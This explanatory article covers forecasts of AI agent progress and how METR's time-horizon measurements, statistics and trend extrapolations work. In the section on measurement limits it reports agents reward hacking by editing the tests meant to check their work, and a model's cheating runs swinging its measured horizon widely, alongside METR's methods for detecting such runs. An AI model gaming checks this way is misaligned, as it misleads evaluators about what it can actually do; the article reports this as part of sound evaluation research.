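# Forecasting how fast AI agents improve, and checking the forecasts against what happened

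## What these forecasts predict and what makes one checkable

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent can open files, run a program, read the error message, change a line and run the program again until it finishes the task or gives up. Forecasters try to predict how long and how difficult a task an agent will be able to finish on its own by a given date, how much more one person will get done with its help, and how this will affect companies' revenue and headcount. Some of their forecasts have come close, and some have missed badly within a year. Others can't be graded because the forecaster never wrote down what would count as being right.

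Two tasks from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) illustrate the range. In one, the agent has to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, which takes a skilled person about nine minutes. In the other, the agent has to rewrite the computationally heavy parts of a Python program for testing trades on past data so that they run on a graphics chip, aiming for a thirtyfold speed-up without breaking anything. That takes a skilled person about eight hours. The paper comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, and its times always refer to people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent that succeeds is usually several times faster, so "an eight-hour task" describes the difficulty of the task and not how long the agent runs.

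An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, points out that testing an agent means testing both together. The same model can score differently in another harness. In one Anthropic experiment, one agent broke a software project into a list of tasks, and a coding agent then built the features one at a time. The company reports that such design choices substantially affect long coding jobs. A forecast about "the best model" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose harness counts.

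A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, a proper grader checks the database for the reservation instead of relying on the report. Scoring rules can also be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result, which the test counted as a failure.

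Benchmarks also become saturated, which means that the best systems solve nearly all of the tasks and the benchmark no longer separates them. METR's own task suite was close to saturation by early 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software tasks in the suite with an estimated human time of more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few tasks left that the model could not do, METR's estimate of its ability had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains the problem this creates for forecasters, who cannot predict how AI several years from now will score on tests hard enough to challenge it, because nobody has built those tests yet.

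### Capability, usefulness and economic effect

Capability is what an agent can do in a test. Usefulness is what it adds to a person's work. Economic effect is how it changes revenue, jobs and the size of companies. A forecaster can be right about capability and wrong about the other two.

METR rates a task by how long it takes people who are new to it, as a new hire or a freelancer would be. When Kwa and colleagues tested this method on real changes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If those ratios held generally, a task that METR rates at eight hours would take an insider between about half an hour and an hour and a half. An agent with "eight-hour" ability may therefore save an experienced employee much less than a day.

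Test tasks also differ from real jobs. A computer must be able to mark them, which rules out most work whose quality is a matter of judgement. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* stresses other differences that METR itself lists: the agent never has to deal with other agents, it rarely has to conserve a scarce resource, and few of the tasks penalise mistakes. METR has since tested models on some work that needs judgement. In November 2026 it had them design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

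METR's best-known figures concern tasks that an agent completes half the time, and Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar for anything one would depend on. This is a fair objection about practical use but a weaker one about the trend, since Kwa and colleagues found that the task length agents manage at 80% success grew at nearly the same rate as at 50%. Even an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts gets three in a row right only about 42% of the time, and if nobody knows which attempt failed, a person has to check all of them.

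People are also poor judges of the result. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, software developers estimated that AI tools made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower, according to The Indian Express. METR later estimated that the effect had probably become a speed-up of about 20%, and neither the slowdown nor the speed-up could be read from a benchmark.

Revenue is a step beyond usefulness, and it can turn out higher than forecast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Their median forecasts for several benchmarks were close to the outcome, but they expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Revenue depends on how many customers buy, at what price and for which jobs, and a benchmark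 score determines none of these. Benchmarks therefore measure something different from real-world impact, rather than simply exaggerating it.

### The parts of a checkable forecast

Cotra's January 2026 forecast has most of what makes a forecast checkable. She predicted the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of 2026. This is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an agent has an even chance of completing. Her median was 24 hours, meaning she thought the true value was equally likely to be above or below that. She gave a one-in-five chance to anything below about 15 hours (her 20th percentile) and the same chance to anything above about 40 hours (her 80th). By March, Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and she had abandoned these numbers for a guess of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

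A forecast's conditions are the assumptions that have to hold for it to count. Typical conditions are that somebody still runs the test, that the model is available to the public, or that the agent gets one attempt rather than ten. If the forecast leaves them out, the forecaster can use them later as an excuse for being wrong.

Resolving a forecast means deciding what the outcome was, under a rule fixed in advance. Many forecasts fail at this step. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and its estimates for many existing models changed. In March METR (2026) described correcting a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave a further update, which added far longer tasks, according to Newsroom America. A rule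 that specifies only "METR's figure" could therefore give several answers for the same model.

The survey that Epoch AI analysed had most of the other problems. One question, about whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI abolished the category. The result for RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, came from a model that had attempted only five of them. The revenue question was about annualised revenue, the current rate scaled up to a year, which a hurried reader could confuse with the year's total. The OpenAI part of that question's starting figure was also some months old.

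Take, then, the claim that agents will soon do a day's work. "Soon" needs a date. "A day's work" could be one coherent eight-hour task or fifty small ones, and METR would not count the fifty as a long task, since many workers could split them up. "Do" needs a success rate. In January 2026 someone could have tightened the claim like this (the probability is invented):

> There is a 40% chance that, on 31 December 2026, the longest 80% time horizon METR has published for any publicly available model will be at least eight hours, as measured on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite in the harness METR chose. If METR stops using that suite, its last published figure on it counts.

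Time Horizon 1.1 is the enlarged suite of January 2026. Someone who cares more about real work could go to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. For tasks of four to eight human hours the estimate was 35% in October 2026, up from 13% in March. A second version might run:

> There is a 30% probability that OpenAI will report a success rate of at least 80% for October 2027 on research tasks of four to eight hours, using the method of its November 2026 report. If OpenAI has not published that month's success rate on these tasks, using the same method, by 31 March 2028, the forecast is void.

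Both are fair readings of the vague sentence, and one could easily turn out true and the other false, so a forecaster who says only "a day's work" can claim whichever comes true.

### The growth formula

Most forecasts of task length start from the assumption that it keeps doubling at a steady pace:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/D)

Here h₀ is the task length today, t is the time from now, and D is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. When t equals D the exponent is 1 and the length has doubled; when t equals 2D it has quadrupled. Start from five hours, roughly what METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, and compare two doubling times:

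| Months from start | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 4 | 10 hours | 7.4 hours |
| 8 | 20 hours | 11 hours |
| 12 | 40 hours | 16.4 hours |

After a year, the two assumptions give forecasts that already differ by more than a factor of two. Those forecasts are close to the ends of Cotra's interval of 15 to 40 hours, so the interval roughly covers the disagreement about which doubling time is right but leaves little room for faster growth.

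Taking logarithms to base 2 on both sides turns the formula into

log₂ h(t) = log₂ h₀ + t/D

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/D. On a logarithmic axis equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from eight to sixteen, and a quantity that doubles on schedule climbs by the same amount in each period. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line to the logarithm of the time horizon for models from 2019 to 2025 and got a doubling time of 207 days.

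Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that the apparent speed-up of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact, citing the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. That interval spans about 3.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the error bar for this one model covers more than a year of progress.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the usual measure for a forecast that gives a probability. It is (p − outcome)², where p is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A 60% forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. One who believes 60% and says so can expect 0.24 on average, while one who says 100% instead can expect 0.40.

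The survey's median forecaster gave 60% to a rise in OpenAI's cybersecurity risk rating, 65% to a rise for model autonomy and 30% to a rise for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, for scores of 0.16, about 0.12 and 0.49. The average is just under 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% to every question. Three questions show very little about anyone's skill, but they do show how much one confident miss can worsen an average score.

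For a quantity that grows by doubling, the natural measure of error is the number of doublings, log₂(actual/forecast). If the forecast is a horizon of 10 hours and the outcome is 40, the error is log₂ 4 = +2 doublings. If the outcome is 5 hours, the error is −1. Percentages treat overestimates and underestimates unequally. A forecast of 10 hours is off by 300% if the outcome is 40, but a forecast of 40 is off by only 75% if the outcome is 10, though both are wrong by a factor of four. The revenue forecast of $16 billion was +0.93 doublings off the actual figure of $30.4 billion.

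Multiplying the error by the doubling time D converts it into calendar time. If D is four months, an error of +2 doublings means the forecast ran eight months behind events. This can make large gaps seem smaller. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings, or a little over two years at four months each. But the conversion works only if the quantity is doubling at that pace, and Naam argues that on real research work it is not. Measuring error in doublings also doesn't suit benchmark scores capped at 100%, since a score of 60% can't double. Percentage points are better for those.

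It takes many forecasts to judge whether a forecaster's intervals are the right width. About 60% of outcomes should fall between the stated 20th and 80th percentiles. If nearly all of them do, the intervals are too wide, and if few do, they are too narrow.

### Who makes these forecasts

Evaluators such as METR measure agents and extend their own trends. Scenario writers describe the future in a dated story, as the AI Futures Project did in AI 2027. Survey panels pool many people's guesses, though the 421 respondents in Epoch AI's analysis were mostly junior and already expected fast progress. Company heads can see internal data that outsiders can't, but they also have products and shares to sell. Critics such as Marcus, Witkin and Naam mostly dispute what the measurements mean. These groups are connected. Cotra, who came third in the survey, later joined METR, whose office is one floor below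 that of the AI Futures Project.

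## Measuring how long a task an agent can finish

Most of these forecasters and most of their critics start from METR's time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. No single test is useful for comparing GPT-2, a model from 2019, with Claude Opus 4.6, because GPT-2 would fail anything hard enough to challenge Opus 4.6. Timing people lets METR put a ten-second task and a ten-hour task on the same scale, then look for the task length at which each model starts to fail more often than it succeeds.

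### Tasks and human timings

METR drew its original 170 tasks from three suites. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) contains 66 single steps of a software developer's work, which take 1 to 30 seconds each, according to Second Thoughts. Even the oldest models can pass some of them. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 longer problems, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The remaining seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours but don't finish. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 HCAST tasks, dropped 15 tasks and revised 53, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

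To find out how long a task is, METR pays professionals to do it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the agent will get. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. A task typically gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, which is the nth root of the product of n completion times. If three people need two, four and eight hours, the task counts as four hours (the cube root of 64), while the ordinary average would be 4 hours 40 minutes. The geometric mean suits these data because human times are roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, meaning that someone is about as likely to need twice the typical time as half of it.

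Discarding failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed the longest are the most likely to give up. The contractors' lack of context makes tasks look longer, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

METR has no valid timings for 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, often because too few people succeeded. For these tasks, it uses an estimate from an expert, who may be the task's author or someone else who knows the task well.

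### Running the agents

When a new model comes out, METR first tries it on a small set of practice tasks to pick a harness and fix failures unrelated to ability, such as a tool call in the wrong format. It then starts six independent runs on every task in the main set, roughly a thousand in total, each with a limit on time and on the amount of text the model can produce. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but METR needs at least one or two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to check suspicious runs by hand.

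Each run ends as a pass or a failure. The time the agent took doesn't enter the calculation.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

METR then fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes, to each model's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h50 − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h50 is the 50% time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. If t equals h50, the difference in the brackets is zero, exp(0) is 1, and p is one half. Every doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), by β. The larger β is, the more quickly the model goes from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing as tasks get longer.

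METR chooses the values of h50 and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to tasks in large families of near-variants, so a family of sixteen tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

To get the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8. Then exp(−β(log₂ h50 − log₂ h80)) has to equal 0.25, which means that

β(log₂ h50 − log₂ h80) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386

and therefore

h80 = h50 × 2^(−1.386/β)

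On the original suite, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. The ratio of these times in minutes is 289/27, or about 10.7, which is 3.42 doublings. β is therefore 1.386/3.42, or about 0.41. This makes the curve shallow, giving Opus 4.5 about a 72% chance on a one-hour task, 43% on an eight-hour task, and 28% on a task that takes a person 24 hours.

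An agent's chance of success can differ widely between tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon on the original suite was 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. The model passed about a third of them every time and failed about a third every time. On the rest, its results varied between attempts.

### The measured horizons

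The table below follows the record from GPT-4 to METR's update of 20 November 2026. The original-suite figures for o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a running post on the forum LessWrong. The newest entry comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relays a report by the news outlet The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That figure is rounded and second-hand, so a trend fit should not treat it as being as exact as the others. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

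| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | March 2026 correction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.1 | 3.5 min | – | before | METR |
| o1 | 1.1 | 40 min | – | after | Lee |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.1 | 1 h | – | before | METR |
| o3 | original | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | before | tdo |
| Grok 4 | original | 1 h 50 min | – | before | tdo |
| GPT-5 | original | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | before | tdo |
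| GPT-5 | 1.1 | 3 h 34 min | – | before | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | original | 4 h 49 min (1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) | 27 min | before | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.1 | 5 h 20 min | – | before | METR |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.1 | about 6 h | – | after | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | before | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 | about 12 h (5.3 to 66 h) | – | after | Cotra |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 1.1 | at least 16 h | – | after | METR |
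| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.1 | 11.3 h, 71 h or over 270 h | – | after | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra | TH2 | about a work week | – | after | Faisal |

GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by more than an hour between its two rows, although the model had not changed. The same switch of task suites raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 by only about half an hour. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models for Time Horizon 1.1 and found most of the new values inside the old intervals, but those intervals are wide. A chart that mixes suites can therefore show apparent progress that came from the change in tasks.

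The March correction concerned regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted slope from becoming too steep. If the penalty is too strong, the curve is too flat. For a model that passes most of the suite, this overestimates the task length at which it would succeed 50% of the time. That is consistent with the correction, which lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 12.

### Where the measurement breaks down

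To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Its suite is nearly saturated, with few tasks too hard for Opus 4.6, so the upper end of that model's interval is much less certain than the lower end. The lower end is a factor of 2.3 below the estimate, and the upper end is a factor of 5.5 above it. Lee reports that David Rein of METR has urged people to take warnings about this noise literally.

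A couple of tasks can greatly change the estimated horizon. Suppose a suite has twenty tasks of about eight hours and nothing longer, and that β is 0.4. If a model solves 12 of them, the curve passes through 60% at eight hours and reaches 50% one doubling later, at about 16 hours. If the model solves 14, the curve passes through 70% at eight hours and reaches 50% at about 35 hours. The two extra successes more than double the horizon, and both estimates are longer than any task in the suite.

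Human timings are also scarcest for the longest tasks. Cotra points out that the completion times for long tasks are more often guesses. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that the tasks driving the original calculation mostly took its contractors eight hours or less. METR's intervals can't be relied on to reflect errors in the guessed times. To compute them, METR redraws tasks and runs at random many times, refits the curve each time, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the answers. If the human time for a task is wrong, it is wrong in every refit. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on Time Horizon 1.1.

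An agent can cheat, or "reward hack", by getting the scoring program to record a pass without doing the task, for instance by editing the test meant to check its work. METR looks for such runs using keyword searches, language models and manual checks, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, the estimate depended more on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated than on anything else. The 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on that choice. The gap between the lowest and highest figures is about four and a half doublings, more than the entire increase from o1 to Opus 4.6.

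No rule for scoring runs in which the model cheated is clearly right. Counting them as failures gives the lowest horizon, but treats the model as unable to do tasks it may have been able to do honestly. Counting them as successes gives the highest horizon, but credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them probably biases the result too, because an agent has most reason to cheat where the honest route is hard, so the remaining runs will tend to be the easier ones. METR did not regard its figures for this model as robust. A horizon forecast now needs to specify the scoring rule as well as the task suite.

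### What TH2 repairs

TH2 came with the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, and it mainly improves on the earlier task set by adding harder tasks. These include far longer tasks and, according to Newsroom America, more open-ended ones that call for judgement. METR can again find tasks that the best models fail at, and it no longer has to estimate a work-week horizon by extending a curve past the last data point.

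Measuring human times remains a problem, and longer tasks make it worse. Four attempts at a task that takes a month of full-time work would take METR about 640 hours of skilled labour. Suites of tasks this long will have to rely on estimates of human times. Longer tasks also don't settle how to score cheating. Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that capabilities are improving rapidly "and are getting harder to measure", which is a fair description.

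Extending the scale to longer tasks also carries a risk. A month before the update, Nguyen and Fithian warned that difficulty for an AI might not keep rising in step with human time once tasks take people longer than about 30 hours, the limit of the existing suite. A three-week task might be barely harder for an agent than a one-week task, or far harder.

### Statistical checks

Several statisticians have reanalyzed METR's public data to see whether other methods would give different horizons. Alexander Barry did this for METR itself, in a study that METR's *Notes* date to March 2026. He tried other curve shapes and fitting methods, and found that predictions for tasks outside the fitted data improve if all models share a single slope β and differ only in their horizons. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison, and the shared slope did better on 11 of their 12 measures.

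In the table, Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on the original suite is more than double GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon is only two minutes longer. A good part of this contrast is probably noise from fitting a separate slope to each model. A shared slope predicts better, and it makes h80 the same fraction of h50 for every model, so the contrast can't arise. The 80% figures therefore don't by themselves show that Opus 4.5 is hardly any more reliable than GPT-5.

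Barry also looked at errors in the human times. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes his method as simulation-extrapolation, which means adding extra random error to the human times, seeing how the horizons change, and extrapolating back to the case of no error. Errors in the human times usually flatten the fitted curve, which moves the 50% and 80% points further apart. For example, if METR labels an eight-hour task as a two-hour task, an agent's failure on it looks like an unexpected failure on a short task.

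Tasks that take humans the same time can differ in how hard they are for an AI. Zhao cites an analysis by Moss (2026) that gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around the level predicted from how long it takes humans. The curve for a typical task then differs from the average curve over all tasks, and the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten. If the scatter is symmetric, the two curves still meet at 50%. So the 80% horizon, though it sounds more cautious, can depend far more on the choice of statistical model than the 50% horizon does.

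In METR's formula, each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They found that difficulty rose by about the same amount with each doubling over most of the range, but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equally tall on METR's chart. Their fits beat the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures, mostly because they better describe models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of those models' horizons moved outside METR's original confidence intervals.

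The climb from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 fell almost entirely within this flat stretch, so it was a smaller advance than the chart suggests. That isn't true of the later climb. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted their model's raw ability scores, without converting them into minutes, the rescaled plot was almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to track ability well even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate.

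Zhao instead examines what happens during a task. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that agents have a "half-life", meaning that they have the same chance of failing in every minute of human-equivalent work. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. But the curves METR fits are often flatter. Opus 4.5's curve gives it a 40% chance of completing a task twice as long as its horizon, where a constant failure rate would give 25%. Ord and others later concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task.

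Zhao shows that the curve can't support this conclusion. If half of the tasks are easy for the agent and half are hard, each with its own constant failure rate, nearly all the successes on long tasks will be on easy ones. The average curve will then flatten as if the failure rate fell during a task, even though it stays constant on each one. Running the same task repeatedly can help distinguish this effect from a real fall in the failure rate. For five leading models on the original suite, Zhao's estimates count against a constant or falling failure rate, under assumptions that the data can't verify. On Time Horizon 1.1, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. Even the result on the original suite could mean either that agents fail more as a task goes on or that human time is only a loose measure of how hard a task is. Deciding between these explanations would require testing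 agents on the same task at several lengths.

### Objections to the people METR timed

Witkin says METR bases its results on "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers", and that it has been less open about this than about how unrealistic its tasks are. The sample is small, with about four attempts per task. If individual times typically vary by a factor of two, the mean of four is uncertain by a factor of about 1.4.

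Errors in task length affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. If METR's contractors are all twice as slow as the right comparison group, every task length and every horizon is twice as long as it should be. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line moves up by one doubling and its slope stays the same. Random errors in single tasks also tend to average out when there are many tasks.

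An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If the timings are right for one-hour tasks but double the true time for 16-hour tasks, a model that went from 1 to 16 hours on METR's scale actually went from 1 to 8, which is three doublings instead of four. METR can't rule this out, because the longest tasks have the fewest timings and the most guesses. Witkin's objection is therefore weak against the early part of the curve but fairly strong against the most recent part, which forecasters care about most.

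### Objections to human time and to the 50% bar

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the care that went into METR's tasks but reject human time as the scale for difficulty. One task, with a 3,000-word specification, is to write code that processes payments and catches duplicates across time zones and currencies. METR's data give the human time as 23 hours 37 minutes, and Marcus and Davis see no good reason to treat that number as the task's difficulty for a machine. Other examples support them. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers takes a person many minutes and a computer a fraction of a second, while language models long struggled to count the letters in a word, which takes a person seconds.

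The best reply to Marcus and Davis is that human time only has to predict a task's difficulty for an AI in practice. Nguyen and Fithian find that it does this well across METR's suite of software tasks, except for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes. But this result doesn't automatically carry over to other kinds of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's own finding that human time had little to do with AI success on video-understanding tasks, and to a study by Mertens and colleagues (2026) that found the same weakness across a broad range of economically relevant work. Marcus and Davis are therefore wrong about METR's software tasks, but their criticism does apply to any attempt to read "a 12-hour horizon" as a statement about work in general.

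The logistic formula can quantify their complaint about the 50% bar. On Opus 4.5's curve, the 95% horizon is about two minutes and the 99% horizon is about seven seconds. METR replies that it can't measure the 99% horizon properly because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones would ruin the result. It expects the trend at high reliability to look like the trends at 50% and 80%, which is plausible but untested.

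How much the low bar matters depends on whether someone checks the work. A comment under Marcus's later article argues that a 50% success rate greatly helps a researcher who reviews every result and keeps the good ones, but is a disaster for a company that sends the output straight to customers, which would need 95% to 99.9%.

But two minutes is too pessimistic a figure for that company, because an agent's failures cluster on particular tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and followed the fitted curve. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría (2026) of the task length at which a model has an even chance of passing four runs out of four. On average, that length is only about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If a model were equally likely to fail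 every task of a given length, GPT-5's curve would make it almost eight times shorter. A model can therefore do some long tasks dependably, and a company that identifies them can hand over tasks much longer than two minutes. It has to identify them through repeated trials, because a task's length isn't enough to tell whether the model will do it dependably.

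## Extending a trend in task length or test scores

A measured horizon describes one model at one moment. Forecasting from a series of horizons requires choosing what to plot, which models to include and what kind of curve to fit. Two forecasters who agree on every measurement can make these choices differently and get values for next year that differ by a factor of five.

### What the starting year does

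In January 2026 METR fitted exponential lines to the 50% horizon over three periods. The doubling time was 196.5 days for models since 2019, 130.8 days for models since 2023 and 88.6 days for models since 2024. Start all three lines from the 320 minutes METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. After a year, the slowest gives

320 × 2^(365/196.5) ≈ 1,160 minutes

or about 19 hours. The same sum gives 37 hours with a doubling time of 130.8 days and 93 hours with 88.6 days.

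The starting value is also uncertain, but this matters less. METR's upper bound for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its estimate, a difference of 1.2 doublings. The slowest and fastest lines are almost 2.3 doublings apart after one year, and the gap keeps growing.

A trend line that starts in 2019 is fitted to more models than one that starts later, and it covers time horizons from seconds to hours, so one bad estimate hardly moves it. Its weakness is the assumption that GPT-2's results help predict how fast models will improve in 2026. METR also didn't re-estimate the models from before 2023 for Time Horizon 1.1, so the early part of the line comes from the old task suite.

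A trend line that starts in 2024 is based on few models, and the newest of them fall in the range where METR knows least about how long its tasks take people. METR had timed people on only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Choosing the starting year after seeing an upward bend in the chart will also make the slope steeper, even if the bend was due to chance.

The bend in 2024 probably wasn't just chance. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability at about the time companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But those measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for answers that pass a check. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have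 sped up as much in work whose results are harder to check.

METR's 2026 measurements allow a rough test. The table below extends each line from Opus 4.5 to the approximate date of four later models.

| Model | Months after Opus 4.5 | Line from 2019 | Line from 2023 | Line from 2024 | Measured 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5 | 7 h | 8 h | 10 h | about 12 h (5.3 to 66 h) |
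| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | about 4 | 8 h | 10 h | 14 h | at least 16 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 7 | 11 h | 16 h | 28 h | 11.3 h, 71 h or over 270 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 9 | 14 h | 23 h | 45 h | about a work week (TH2) |

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are above all three lines, although the interval for Opus 4.6 contains them all. GPT-5.6 Sol is on the 2019 line if the runs in which it cheated count as failures, and far above the 2024 line if they count as successes.

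Astra is more informative, because METR measured it on the harder tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November. If a work week means 40 hours, the horizon doubled 2.9 times in a little over nine months, or about once every 3.2 months. That is closer to the 2024 line than to the 2023 line. This estimate compares a rounded figure from a new suite with a figure from an old one, and an error of 25% in either would change the doubling time by about a tenth. The 2019 line predicted 14 hours for Astra, and an error of that size is too small to explain the difference. METR's November update also found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America.

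### Exponential, S-shaped and accelerating curves

According to its tracker, METR chose an exponential because it fitted the models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than the alternatives METR tried. These included a straight line, which adds the same number of hours each month, and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. An exponential also has only two adjustable numbers, the starting value and the doubling time, so a forecaster has little room to tune it. But METR ran this comparison before any of the models in the table above existed, so the comparison can't show whether the curve has since changed.

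An S-shaped, or logistic, curve starts like an exponential and then levels off towards a ceiling L:

h(t) = L / (1 + (L/h₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/D))

Something will presumably slow the growth eventually. Companies can't multiply their spending on chips and training every year forever, and if reinforcement learning caused the speed-up of 2024, the gains may shrink once it already takes up much of the training budget. METR objects that it has seen no slowdown in the horizons, and that nobody can tell from the early part of an S-shaped curve where it will level off. For example, two such curves could both start at five hours with an initial doubling time of four months, but have ceilings of 100 and 1,000 hours. After four months, they would be at 9.5 and just under 10 hours. After two years, they would be at 77 and 243 hours. No measurement of a current model is precise enough to choose between them,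 so an S-shaped curve gives a forecaster almost nothing to use for next year, even though it may well be right in the long run.

A curve can also be steeper than an exponential. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The second then takes 3.6 months, the third 3.24 months, and so on. The first n doublings take

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

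As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 40 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 40 months, and the horizon becomes infinite at that point. This is how the three curves compare if they all start from five hours:

| Months from start | Exponential | S-shaped, ceiling 1,000 h | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 h | 10 h | 10 h |
| 12 | 40 h | 39 h | 52 h |
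| 24 | 320 h | 243 h | about 2,100 h |
| 36 | 2,560 h | 720 h | about 19 million h |
| 40 | 5,120 h | 837 h | infinite |

Nineteen million hours is more than nine thousand years of full-time work, so the formula stops describing anything real well before month 40. The date at which the horizon becomes infinite is also very sensitive to the assumed 10% speedup. It moves to month 80 if each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, and to month 27 if each takes 15% less. In the example, the second doubling is only 12 days shorter than the first, a difference far too small to detect given METR's error bars.

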